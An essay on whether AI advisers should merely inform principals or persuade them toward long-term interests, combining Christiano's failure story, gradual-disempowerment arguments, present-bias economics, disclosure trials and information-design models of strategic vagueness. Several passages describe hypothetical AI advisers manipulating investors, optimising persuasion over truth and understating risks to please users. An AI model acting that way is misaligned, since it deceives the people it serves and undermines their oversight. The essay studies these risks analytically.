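# Should AI advisers persuade people toward their long-term interests or only inform them?

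## The proposal for AI advisers and the choice between informing and persuading

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a person or organisation information and advice about a decision but leaves the decision to them. The adviser's principal is whoever receives the advice and makes the decision, such as a patient, a company, a city council or a government. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study mostly by researchers at Google, says that AI assistants could become counsellors people turn to even when making long-term plans and choosing life goals.

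Many decisions of this sort require a sacrifice now for a larger benefit years later, and people often put off the sacrifice. An adviser can simply show the principal where the delay leads, or it can also try to change the principal's mind. The choice matters to AI safety in particular because one hopeful account of how people could stay in control of a world full of AI systems depends on what they do after an honest adviser gives them bad news.

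### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described how advanced AI could go badly without any single hostile machine seizing power. The first half of his story depends on some goals being easier to pursue by trial and error than others. When a goal can be measured over a short period, people can try many actions and keep whatever raises the measurement. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test one message after another, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search it for the action that ends in a vote for Alice. A campaigner might instead want to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her victory would help to create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is little use for this goal because the result takes years to show, and by then it is hard to tell which piece of help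 produced it.

Christiano lists several pairs of this kind. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising somebody's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life. His first example is that persuading a person is easier to measure than helping that person figure out what is true. A developer who scores an adviser by how many principals change their minds will get a system that changes minds, and the score will not show whether the principals understand more than they did before.

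Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal because it lets people try a huge number of strategies. In Christiano's story, companies keep delivering value as measured by profit, but eventually they make that profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces make the public feel safer by hiding their own failures. Investors want to use their gains to affect the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have. For a while people notice such failures and patch them with better measures and ad hoc rules, but in time the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people rely on trial and error for that too. People do get richer for part of this time. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

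### Faulty systems and short-sighted people

Christiano offered this as a picture of what follows if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their principals want. On that reading the fault lies in the systems, since the investors' advisers pursue a proxy without the investors ever finding out. But he also expects machine learning to amplify institutional and social habits that already favour measurable goals. He says that in the short term the trend would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, and that people could argue in good faith about whether the AI systems' implicit purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

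So the drift could also come from people. A company's AI systems can do exactly what its managers ask, and the managers can ask for the best possible results next quarter. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that small, steady gains in AI capability could end with people losing their influence, even without a coordinated bid for power by machines, because machine alternatives would outcompete people in almost every social role, including decision-making.

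Whether more advice can help depends on what causes the drift. It might help if the cause is human short-sightedness, but it will not help if the systems are misaligned, because the advice comes from the same faulty systems.

### The hopeful reply

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, makes a short case for honest advice. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, these people can have truthful, superintelligent assistants to tell them that their present course leads to catastrophe. The author presumes that they would want such assistants, and that such a small group, with strong selfish reasons to keep its power, could coordinate to change course. The author guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power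 or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The reasoning also applies to people other than presidents and chief executives. It relies on legible consequences, which are the likely results of a choice, stated so that the principal can understand them. An intent-aligned adviser forecasts where each option leads and explains the forecast. The principal does not want the bad outcome and so picks another option, without the adviser having to manipulate them or even argue.

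The principal may never ask the adviser, or may prefer one with better news. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to build the best case against its own conclusion, and in that scenario people become "short termist" and claim not to care about what happens 20 years from now, which is a convenient excuse for what they are already doing. Most of them choose AI products that play down the risks. Some firms still sell truthful systems, but rivals deny that those systems are more truthful, and users ignore the rigorous studies showing that they are. The popular systems become more accurate where users can check them but continue to understate future dangers.

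A principal may also understand the forecast and want to act on it, but be unable to do so alone. Christiano expects that states that slowed down substantially would rapidly fall behind, economically and militarily. Giving one such state a better argument would not reduce the pressure from its competitors.

But the reply has trouble even without flattering products or rival states. Suppose the principal asks, gets an honest answer, understands it, has the power to act, and still takes the short-term option. One common reason is present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate benefits and burdens. Sometimes the principal has good grounds for preferring the nearer benefit. Either way, intent alignment does not by itself settle what the adviser should do next, because the principal may want both to avoid the bad outcome later and to avoid the burden today, and these wants conflict.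 A developer could describe the adviser as intent-aligned whether it presses the point, which serves the first want, or drops the subject, which serves the second.

### Informing, persuading and related terms

Informing means giving relevant facts and forecasts without trying to bring about a particular choice. An adviser that informs can still answer every question the principal asks, including what will happen if they wait. An adviser that recommends also names the option it judges best, perhaps with its reasons, but does not try to secure agreement. Persuading means trying to bring about a particular belief or choice through communication. In practice, the difference between recommending and persuading shows mostly after a refusal, when an adviser that persuades makes another argument instead of letting the matter rest.

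Rational persuasion is honest because it relies on true and relevant reasons. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that persuades a user to exercise by explaining how exercise benefits the heart. They consider such persuasion generally ethically unproblematic, except when it causes harm, but they raise a doubt about choices that change what a person values, such as becoming a parent.

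Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but some cases are clear. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant trained to keep users engaged. It withholds information about the risks of excessive exercise and exploits users' worries about their bodies, with a pop-up about staying "date ready", until the users injure themselves.

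Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choice for their own good, without their consent. It can take many forms, and not all of them involve manipulation. A doctor who, for a patient's own good, hides a risk so that the patient will accept an operation is being paternalistic by manipulating them. A government that bans a drug to protect its users is also being paternalistic, even if it manipulates no one.

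Epistemic autonomy is a person's control over how they form and revise their own beliefs. They can lose some of it even if all the beliefs they end up with are true, for instance by letting a trusted adviser decide which questions are worth asking.

### Two postponed decisions

Two invented cases make the differences easier to see. The figures in them are as fictional as the people.

In the first, a 58-year-old woman has high blood pressure, and eighteen months ago her doctor offered her a daily tablet to lower it. She means to start, but the first few weeks often bring dizziness and tiredness, and work is busy, so six times she has decided to begin next month. Out of 100 people like her, 10 will have a stroke or a heart attack in the next ten years if they don't take the tablets, and 7 will if they do.

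An adviser that only informs would give her those two numbers and tell her how common the side effects are and how soon they usually pass. It would add that waiting one more month makes almost no difference to her risk, but that she has put off the decision six times and would lose a good part of the protection if she kept delaying for several years. Then it would stop, and if she answered that she would start next month, it would accept that and help with whatever she asked next.

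An adviser that persuades would start from the same facts and try to get her to begin. It might say, "I think you should start this Friday," and explain that the first dizzy hours would then fall on a weekend. It would remind her that she hopes to travel when she retires and that a stroke could prevent that. It would point out that work was busy on the six earlier occasions too. If she still said next month, it would ask what would be different then. All of this counts as rational persuasion so long as the reasons are true and bear on her decision. An adviser would be manipulating her if it falsely told her the clinic was about to run out of the tablets, or if it held back its message until the week of her brother's funeral because she would be easier to frighten then.

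In the second case, the principal is a board of seven people who run the water utility of a town with 400 kilometres of mains, many of them old. The engineers want to replace 8 kilometres a year, which would renew the network in 50 years. The budget covers only 2 kilometres a year, which would take 200 years. The full programme would add 9 per cent to household bills, and every spring the board votes to postpone the increase for another year. The engineers forecast that if the board keeps doing this, burst mains will rise from 60 a year to 110 within fifteen years, and emergency repairs will by then cost more each year than the replacement programme.

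The informing adviser would give the board a paper with the costs and expected bursts under each option, the uncertainty in the forecast, and the effect of higher bills on the poorest households. The persuading adviser would include all of that and end by urging the board to approve the programme tonight and spread the increase over three years. It would remind the board of its published promise of a reliable supply, and compare last winter's repair bill with the cost of replacing the pipes in those streets before they burst. If members objected that this is a bad year to raise bills, the adviser would reply that the board has given that reason five years running. If the board voted to defer again, the adviser would bring a revised case to the next meeting.

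The patient will live with the results of her own delay, but most of the board's present members will have left before the worst of the bursts, and customers who never voted on the matter will pay for them. The board's long-term interest is therefore less clear than the patient's, and an adviser that presses the board may be doing so on somebody else's behalf.

### Four positions

There are at least four views about what an adviser should do with principals like these.

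- It should only inform. The adviser makes the consequences legible, answers questions and leaves the choice alone, even when it expects the principal to regret it.
- It should recommend and argue openly. The adviser names the option it favours and defends it with true and relevant reasons, and the principal can see that it is doing so. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that developers could train assistants to tell users when they are trying to influence them, and by what method.
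- It should steer for the principal's good. The adviser chooses whatever wording, timing and emphasis will move the principal towards their long-term interest, without asking first and perhaps without drawing attention to it. A familiar model, which Gabriel and colleagues mention, comes from German motorways: lines across the road lie closer and closer together before a dangerous stretch, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and slow down.
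- It should press only with prior consent, meaning permission that the principal has given beforehand. Without that permission the adviser informs; with it, the adviser may argue harder or hold the principal to a plan. Gabriel and colleagues find it plausible that assistants may use some kinds of pre-commitment and prompting to help users reach long-term goals in fitness or finance. The patient, for instance, could tell her adviser in a quiet week to keep asking until she has taken the first tablet.

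## Why clear information can leave a short-sighted choice unchanged

A clear forecast can correct a false belief, but it doesn't address the other reasons people make short-sighted choices. A patient who has seen how far her tablets would lower her risk may still postpone them because she wrongly believes, for instance, that the dizziness they cause lasts for months. Or her beliefs may be accurate, but she may give the dizziness too much weight because it would begin tomorrow. A water board member may delay work on the pipes because he could lose his seat over higher bills, and most of the bursts will come after he has left. An adviser sees much the same refusal in each case.

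### How present bias reverses a plan

Economists often describe present bias with a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight because it comes later. *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) used the formula to describe how people alive now care about later generations, but less than about themselves. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied it to a single consumer, treated as a series of selves who take turns deciding.

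The formula has two parameters, beta (β) and delta (δ). An outcome now counts in full, and an outcome t periods from now counts for β × δᵗ of its full value, so the weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Delta represents ordinary impatience and reduces an outcome's value by the same proportion for each further period of delay. Beta applies a single reduction to every future outcome, however distant.

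A person with a beta of 1 can be very impatient and still be consistent. If nothing else changes, a plan that looks right to her in advance will still look right when the day comes. With a beta below 1, she may change her mind, because the plan's drawbacks matter more to her once they are immediate.

Suppose a person has a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1, and an action takes 6 units of well-being from her on the day and gives her 10 one period later. In advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so she halves both and values the action at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. She plans to do it. On the day, she counts the loss in full and values the action at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she puts it off. Doing it next time is again worth 2 to her, so she makes the same plan again.

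In the lecture *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, Laibson (2018) works through almost the same case, using exercise that takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 units of benefit. He also cites a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen on snacks. When people chose a snack to eat the following week, a large majority picked something healthy, but when they chose one to eat straight away, a large majority picked something unhealthy. That switch is hard to explain by what people knew about the snacks.

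### What a better forecast can change

Suppose the person thought the benefit was only 8, and an adviser correctly tells her it is 10. She believes the adviser, which raises the action's value to her at the moment of choice from −2 to −1. That is still negative, so she doesn't act.

| Benefit she expects | Value when she plans ahead | Value at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | −2 |
| 10 | 2 | −1 |
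| 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 |

When the time comes, she will act only if she expects a benefit of more than 12, which is the cost divided by beta. In advance, she favours acting if she expects a benefit of more than 6. If the true benefit is between 6 and 12, she will not act on an honest forecast, however clearly the adviser explains it. If the true benefit were 14 and she had believed it was 8, she would act after hearing the forecast. Information changes her choice only if she has underestimated the benefit and the true figure is large enough to outweigh her bias, because it does not change the reduced weight she gives to later benefits.

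This gives an adviser a reason to exaggerate. If it told her that the benefit was 13 instead of 10, she would act, as she herself had planned. It would also have a reason to leave some errors uncorrected, because someone who mistakenly believes the benefit is 13 will act, but will stop if the adviser tells her it is 10.

*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of rules that make firms publish information, describes a possible real case. Viscusi found that both smokers and nonsmokers overestimate the health risks of smoking. If he is right, telling people the true risks could lead more of them to smoke. His finding is disputed. Viscusi was a paid consultant to cigarette companies, and Slovic found that smokers underestimate their own risk even when they don't underestimate the risk to smokers in general. An adviser could also avoid false figures by giving selective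 but truthful warnings, though these raise problems of their own.

An honest adviser can still influence the choice in this example, because information about the immediate burden has more effect than information about the later benefit. If the person learns that the burden will be 4 rather than 6, the action's value on the day rises from −1 to 1 and she does it. With a beta of 0.5, taking one unit off the burden today does as much as adding two units to the later benefit. The patient might therefore respond better to learning how soon the side effects usually pass than to another figure about strokes. Starting just before a weekend and phasing in the rise in water bills also reduce the immediate burden.

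People can also mispredict their own behavior. Economists call a present-biased person naive if she expects to carry out today's plan later, and sophisticated if she foresees that she won't. In Laibson's exercise example, the naive person joins a gym and never goes, while the sophisticated person saves the membership fee. Foreseeing her behavior doesn't get the sophisticated person to exercise, because when the day comes she values exercising at −2 and skipping it at 0.

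Information can make a difference when the action is worth doing even today. If the benefit is 14, starting today is worth 1 to the patient and starting next month seems to be worth 4, so she waits. Next month she faces the same comparison and waits again. If an adviser reminds her that she has already postponed six times, she may become convinced that she would postpone again next month. Her choice is then between 1 and nothing, so she starts today.

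Laibson gives another example, in which the cost of finishing a project grows by half each period until a deadline. With beta at 0.5, a naive person always prefers to wait one more period. If the project costs 1 today and the deadline is ten periods away, the cost reaches about 58 by the time she finishes. A sophisticated person finishes immediately or one period later, because she foresees what her later selves would do. He adds that people seem better at predicting others' procrastination than their own, so an outside adviser may have something to tell them.

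### How strong present bias usually is

A beta of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, but most measured values are higher. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies and estimates beta at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. The bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards that people consume.

With a beta of 0.75, the person in the example needs to expect a benefit above 8, so correcting her belief from 8 to 10 would be enough to make her act. A beta of 0.75 would stop someone who believes an honest forecast from acting only if the benefit exceeds the cost by less than a third. For money, the margin is about 7 per cent. So when somebody passes up a benefit several times larger than the cost, average present bias is a poor explanation, and an adviser should look for a false belief or a cost it has missed.

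Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, compared 220 estimates from 28 articles and found that people are present-biased on average, but that the estimates vary widely between studies. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, asked 697 low-income Chinese high school students to divide food and money between a sooner and a later date. When the students decided on the sooner date, they took 4.2 per cent more food and 7 per cent more money for that day than when they decided in advance. These reversals are modest, but the students' measured preferences also predicted their drinking and academic performance. People who have put off the same decision six times are presumably more present-biased than average.

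Other people look short-sighted because they find it difficult to compare rewards at different dates. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, had participants choose between restaurant vouchers valid at different dates, or between hypothetical sums of money. After each choice, participants stated how sure they were that it reflected what the later reward was worth to them. Those with doubts treated short and long delays as more alike than they are, so they seemed very impatient about a week's wait and rather patient about a wait of years. The pattern grew stronger when the researchers embedded a maths problem in the task. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, likewise found that making choices over delayed money more complex moved them further from discounting at a constant rate.

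Advice seems to suit people who are uncertain about a trade-off between the present and the future. When Enke and Graeber let participants revise a choice to follow the advice of professional economists, the uncertain ones were twice as likely to do so. But uncertainty was not consistently related to the typical sign of present bias, which is greater impatience about a delay that starts today than about an equally long one that starts later. Someone who is uncertain about the trade-off may therefore welcome advice that a confident procrastinator ignores. The participants were also responding to a recommendation, so the result doesn't show that facts alone would have had the same effect.

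### A trial of free financial advice

The best-known field test of honest advice comes from investment. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), by Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, reports on a trial in which one of Germany's largest brokerages offered free advice to about 8,000 of its several hundred thousand active private customers, chosen at random. According to *Good Financial Advice* (2011), a shorter account by the same researchers, the brokerage emailed these customers in 2009 and telephoned those who didn't respond. The advice came from a computer program that looked for a better balance of risk and return, and the firm took no commission on it during the trial.

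About 5 per cent of the customers, roughly 400 people, accepted the offer. Most followed none of the recommendations, and more than a third traded against them, buying securities the program had not recommended and selling ones it had recommended keeping. Yet the advice was good by the usual standards of finance. It would have spread the customers' risk more widely, partly by cutting the share of German stocks in their portfolios from 52 to 31 per cent. Those who followed it ended up with more efficient portfolios. The customers with the worst past results, who had the most to gain, were among the least likely to accept.

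The trial shows that an adviser can be free, competent and honest and still have little effect, but not why. The 95 per cent who declined never saw their recommendations, so clear information could not have changed their minds. Those who accepted may have found the advice too much work, since following it meant replacing three quarters of the portfolio on average. The researchers mention this explanation but note that these investors already turned over 70 per cent of their portfolios every year, and they suggest that lack of trust may also have mattered. They did not measure anyone's present bias (beta), and the trading records would look the same for a customer who meant to rearrange his portfolio next month and one who thought the program was wrong.

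### When disclosure works

Published warnings and disclosures have also had mixed results. Loewenstein and colleagues quote a summary of about 400 articles on product warning labels, which found no measurable effect on users' behaviour or on safety. They also describe a 2009 American law that had a small effect. It required monthly credit card statements to show how much interest a customer would save by clearing the balance within 36 months instead of making only the minimum payments. A study of 150 million accounts estimated the total saving at 74 million dollars a year. About 3 million borrowers changed their behaviour, saving about 24 dollars each.

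Many people never take in the information. Investors check their portfolios less often after the market falls. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, often decline to be tested until they have symptoms. Meanwhile, they make decisions such as whether to have children much as people do who know they are free of it. Frightening health messages can backfire when they don't offer something the person can do at once, apparently because fear stops people thinking about the risk. An adviser that responds to each refusal with a more alarming forecast could therefore cause the person to stop listening.

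But information has changed behaviour in some trials. In one, some older Americans choosing a drug plan under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, received a letter comparing what each plan would cost them. Of the recipients, 28 per cent switched plans, compared with 17 per cent of the comparison group, and the letter lowered predicted costs by about 100 dollars a year on average. In another experiment, researchers mailed notices to people eligible for a tax credit for workers on low incomes. The basic notice led 14 per cent to claim. A simpler version raised this by 6 percentage points, and a more complicated one lowered it by 4.

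The Medicare letter may have corrected false beliefs about which plan was cheapest, but it also spared people the work of comparing plans, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The tax notice results point more clearly to the work, because the researchers varied how hard the notice was to use. So do the college rankings in *US News & World Report*. Until 1995 the magazine listed the colleges ranked 26 to 50 alphabetically, with each college's rank printed beside its name. Readers could see the ranks but had to do a little sorting themselves, and a change in rank had no effect. Once the magazine listed these colleges in order of rank, the same kind of change had a significant effect.

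These successes fit the earlier arithmetic, in which slightly reducing the burden today can do more than a large correction to the expected later benefit. They are also fairly easy cases, because someone who switches drug plans or claims a tax credit fills in forms once and then gets money. The patient must put up with weeks of side effects and take a tablet every day for a benefit she may never notice. The letters are good evidence that an adviser should do the sorting and paperwork, but weaker evidence that clear information would get her to begin treatment.

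### When delay pays the person who decides

The water board has a different problem, which is that a member makes the decision while other people bear most of the consequences. Suppose replacing the mains would cost the town 6 now and bring it 10 later. One member expects angry voters to make him feel the full 6, but he will have left before most of the benefit arrives and will get only 3 of the 10. He has no present bias, so his beta is 1. His forecast is correct and his plans are consistent. He still votes to defer, because replacing the mains is worth 3 − 6 = −3 to him.

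A board made up of such members looks like a present-biased person from the outside, because every spring it praises the programme and then postpones it. The formula for present bias also fits the board's choices, since Phelps and Pollak devised it to describe people who give later generations less weight than themselves. An adviser that saw only the votes could easily mistake this pattern for a failure of willpower.

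Asking for a decision in advance can help show whether the member is present-biased. If he is, he should be willing to vote today for an increase that starts next spring, because both the cost and the benefit lie in the future. If he is instead worried about an election in two years, he will probably refuse that increase but may accept one that starts after the election. The test isn't conclusive, because a member who refuses both may think that poorer households can't afford higher bills, and he may be right.

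Argument can still change a member's vote if he has misjudged his interests, for instance because voters mind burst pipes more than he thinks, or if he cares about future customers but hasn't given them much thought. Otherwise he can agree with everything the adviser says and vote as before. If he always gets three tenths of the benefit, the town's gain would have to exceed 20 before the programme left him better off, and an honest adviser won't forecast that if the true figure is 10.

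Davidoff and Hill, cited in a review by Loewenstein and colleagues, point out that extensive disclosures failed to keep even sophisticated institutional investors out of the transactions that led to the 2008 financial crisis. These investors had the expertise to read the documents, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain their choices. But a single crisis can't show how much their incentives contributed, and the review also cites a stylised experiment in which disclosure did seem to deter corporate fraud.

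When people are rewarded for a short-sighted choice, informing someone else may help more than informing them. When Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades, customers changed where they ate and the restaurants became cleaner. In the United States, a rule that employers must tell workers about hazardous chemicals appears to have affected employers' decisions more than workers', and to have had more effect where a union could interpret the information and act on it. The water board's adviser could likewise propose sending the engineers' forecast to every customer with the next bill, so that members who voted to defer would have to defend the delay in public. But the adviser works for the board, and the members who would have to approve the mailing are the ones who gain from the delay.

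## What an honest adviser gains and loses by choosing what to say

An honest adviser can't overstate a risk, but it can choose how precisely to report it. A doctor may tell a patient that her risk is 62 per cent, or only that it is high enough to need treatment. Both statements can be true, and they may lead her to different choices. Whether the vaguer one serves her better depends largely on the adviser's message policy, a rule fixed in advance for what to say in each situation.

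### The gap between what a person prefers and what she does

*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) models a person who can enjoy something harmful, such as smoking, today and again tomorrow. Each day's smoking gives her a pleasure worth 1 and carries a risk θ (theta) of a harm worth C two periods later. The adviser knows θ, but the smoker doesn't. She discounts the future by the beta-delta formula.

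On either day, when she decides whether to smoke, she compares a pleasure of 1 with an expected harm of θ × C, which she multiplies by βδ² because it is two periods away. She smokes if θ is below 1/(βδ²C), the behavioural cutoff.

At the start she can also compare smoking on both days with not smoking at all. She counts today's pleasure in full but discounts tomorrow's, so the harm looks larger relative to the two pleasures together than it will relative to each one as it arrives. Smoking on both days is therefore worthwhile only if θ is below the behavioural cutoff multiplied by (1 + βδ)/(1 + δ). This lower number is the welfare cutoff, based on her view of her welfare at the start.

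In the paper's example β is 1/2, δ is 1 and C is 3. The behavioural cutoff is then 2/3 and the welfare cutoff is 1/2, and anyone whose risk lies between them is in a trap. Suppose a woman's risk is 0.6. Smoking today is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.1 to her, so she smokes. Today she values smoking tomorrow at −0.4, so she would like to stop then. But tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, smoking will again seem worth 0.1, and she will smoke again. Smoking on both days is worth −0.3 to her today, so she would rather smoke on neither. Telling her that her risk is exactly 0.6 doesn't help, because she stops only if she believes it is above 2/3.

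### One warning for many different risks

Suppose that people's risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone knows this, but nobody knows her own risk. The following values, calculated from the paper's formulas, measure how good the outcome looks to a person at the start, before she learns anything, with not smoking counted as 0.

If the adviser tells people nothing, each estimates her risk at 1/2. That is below 2/3, so they all smoke on both days. The gains of those at low risk cancel the losses of those at high risk, so the expected value is 0.

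If the adviser tells each person her exact risk, those above 2/3 stop smoking. Those between 1/2 and 2/3 smoke although they would prefer not to, and those below 1/2 smoke and are glad to. The expected value rises to 1/3.

The adviser could instead give the same warning, "your risk is above one half", to everyone for whom it is true. Their risks range from 1/2 to 1 and average 3/4, so each person estimates her own risk at 3/4, which is above 2/3, and stops. Nobody remains in the trap, and the expected value is 3/8.

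The whole gain over full disclosure comes from people with risks between 1/2 and 2/3, who stop because for all they know their risk is 0.9. Everyone who hears the warning estimates their risk at 0.75, which is too high for a woman at 0.6 and too low for a woman at 0.95. The estimate is correct on average, so people who understand the rule have no reason to distrust it. They would have reason to distrust an adviser that told everyone at 0.6 that her risk was 0.75.

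Mariotti and colleagues prove that for any distribution of risks, the best rule with a single cutoff is at least as good for the person, as she judges it at the start, as any truthful rule. The adviser can give exact figures to everyone below the cutoff, because they will smoke either way, and has to be vague only with the people it warns.

### People whom a truthful warning can't reach

A stronger bias makes the warning harder to design. If β falls to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the behavioural cutoff rises to 0.833 and the welfare cutoff to 0.583, again calculated from the paper's formulas. The adviser would like to warn everyone whose risk is above 0.583, but their average risk is only 0.792, which is below the behavioural cutoff. Anyone who heard the warning would estimate her risk at 0.792 and keep smoking, even if her true risk was 0.95.

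To make the warning strong enough, the adviser has to give it to fewer people. The average risk of the people warned reaches 0.833 only if the adviser warns no one whose risk is below 0.667. At exactly 0.833 a person is indifferent, and the paper assumes that she abstains. People with risks between 0.583 and 0.667 would be better off not smoking, by their own initial judgement, but the adviser must not warn them.

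The adviser could reach them by breaking its rule. If it secretly gave the warning to a woman whose risk was 0.6, she would believe that her risk was above 0.667, estimate it at 0.833 and stop. But the warning would be false. If the adviser did this for everyone between 0.583 and 0.667, and people found out, they would take a warning to mean an average risk of 0.792 and nobody would heed it. By trying to persuade another 8 per cent of the population, the adviser would lose its influence over the 33 per cent whom it could warn truthfully.

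The people left out lose nothing compared with full disclosure, since they would also have smoked if told their exact risk. The table compares the policies for three strengths of bias. The last column uses β = 0.75, the average for non-monetary rewards in the meta-analysis of present bias. Values can be compared only within a column, because β enters the calculation.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
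|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cutoff | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Welfare cutoff | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.389 |
| Value if told nothing | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Value if told the exact risk | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Value with the best truthful warning | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.340 |

The warning beats full disclosure by 20 per cent when β is 0.4, but by only 2 per cent when it is 0.75. So in this example, an adviser gains little by withholding figures from a person of average bias. The case for vagueness applies to people with unusually weak self-control or to unusually strong temptations.

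### What has to be true for the warning to work

The results depend on demanding assumptions. The adviser must choose a rule for what to say before it learns anyone's risk and then follow it, and the person must know the rule. The adviser and the person must start with the same beliefs about how risks vary in the population. The person must also be aware of her own bias and interpret each message correctly.

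Smokers may not be so trusting. Mariotti and colleagues cite a study in which many adolescents doubted that the pictures on cigarette packets showed the real harm from smoking, and most thought they showed the worst case. They apparently did not share the health authority's starting beliefs, so a stronger picture might only have confirmed their suspicion.

The adviser must also know how strong the bias is, because a vague warning based on a wrong estimate can do worse than exact figures. Suppose it believes that β is 0.5 and warns everyone whose risk is above 1/2, when β is really 0.4. The people warned estimate their risk at 0.75, but they would need an estimate of 0.833 to stop, so none of them does. The value falls to 0.2, while exact figures would have given 0.333.

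When people differ and the adviser can't tell them apart, the paper finds that a warning in traffic-light colours is often best. Suppose some people have a β of 0.5 and others, with more self-control, have a β of 0.75. The adviser could give a green light below 0.389, a yellow warning from there to 0.5 and a red one above 0.5. Yellow implies an average risk of 0.444, just enough to stop the people with more self-control, while red stops everyone. By the paper's formulas, each group then does as well as it would under a warning designed for it alone. This works because the two values of β are fairly far apart. If the second group's β were 0.6, a yellow warning designed the same way would be too weak to stop them, and the adviser would have to let one group do worse to help the other.

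Finally, the person must have no other source of information. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, study a voter who wants to judge a candidate on policy but fears that a scandal will sway her later. Even if she filters all scandals out of her news feed, she may later come across stories that she can't foresee. If scandals sway her strongly enough, the safest plan therefore includes learning about some of them now. The paper builds on a result by Dworczak and Pavan that no filter guarantees a better worst-case outcome than full disclosure.

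People deciding whether to smoke face a similar difficulty. Suppose the adviser warns a woman that her risk is above 1/2, and a second source correctly tells her it is below 0.8. Her estimate drops from 0.75 to 0.65, and with a β of 0.5 she starts smoking. If her true risk is 0.78, an exact figure from the first adviser would have kept her from starting. Anyone who can ask another AI system the same question is in her position.

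### The same rule with a different purpose

An adviser can use this method without wanting what the person wants. Mariotti and colleagues also consider a health authority that wants to minimize the number of people who consume and a lobbyist who wants to maximize it. Both tell the truth and choose only where to put the cutoff.

With a β of 0.5, the authority could warn everyone whose risk is above 1/3. Their average risk is 2/3, just high enough to make them stop smoking. But people with risks between 1/3 and 1/2 would rather smoke, even by their own judgment at the start, so the value to the average person falls back to 1/3, no better than if she had heard her exact risk. An adviser that cared about her long-term interest, and so gave later harm the same weight as present pleasure, would choose the authority's cutoff.

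With a β of 0.75, people who hear nothing don't smoke. A lobbyist could truthfully reassure everyone whose risk is below 0.889. Their average risk is about 0.444, so they take up smoking, including people for whom it is very likely to do harm. The outcome is worth about −0.22 to the average person, compared with 0 if the lobbyist had kept quiet. A regulator that checked each message for accuracy would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, it would have to examine the lobbyist's rule for choosing whom to reassure and ask why the cutoff is 0.889.

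### Details that make a temptation harder to resist

Smokers in this model suffer from smoking, but people can also suffer from resisting temptation. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask how a benevolent expert should inform someone who finds self-control unpleasant, and conclude that such a person "should not know what he is missing".

In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, the cost of self-control is how much more the most tempting option appeals to a person's impulsive side than the option she chooses. Suppose a woman is saving money and will stay at home whatever she hears. Two resorts tempt her. One will have sun, which would be worth 10 to her impulsive side, and the other rain, worth 0, but she doesn't know which is which. Each trip is worth 5 on average, so her cost of self-control is 5. If an adviser accurately tells her which resort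 will be sunny, she still stays at home, but her cost of self-control doubles because she is now passing up a trip worth 10.

Information about the rewards of patience has no such drawback. In an earlier version of the paper, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) find that an adviser should tell a tempted saver everything about the return on her savings, since that appeals only to her rational side. News about the weather at a holiday resort appeals to her impulsive side, and the adviser may do best to reveal only some of it. This adviser can be exact about the benefits of waiting and need only avoid dwelling on the temptation, which seems a much smaller thing to withhold than the details of the harm that Mariotti and colleagues' adviser leaves vague.

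Some people dislike receiving information even though they need it to decide well. Lipnowski and Mathevet show that an adviser does best by simply recommending an action to them. A doctor can tell a frightened patient which treatment to take without going through the test results.

### When people know that the adviser wants to push

A message policy helps only if the adviser keeps to it after learning the facts. An adviser that isn't bound to its rule may want to break it out of kindness. With a β of 0.5 this doesn't happen, because the rule already covers everyone the adviser would want to warn. With a β of 0.4, the rule leaves out a woman whose risk is 0.6, even though a single warning would help her. The adviser would want to warn her and everyone else above 0.583. If people can't check its statements, they will expect this and estimate the risk behind any warning at 0.792. Warnings then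 stop no one, and the value falls to 0.2. These people do worse with a caring adviser that has no binding rule than with one that reads out exact figures they can verify.

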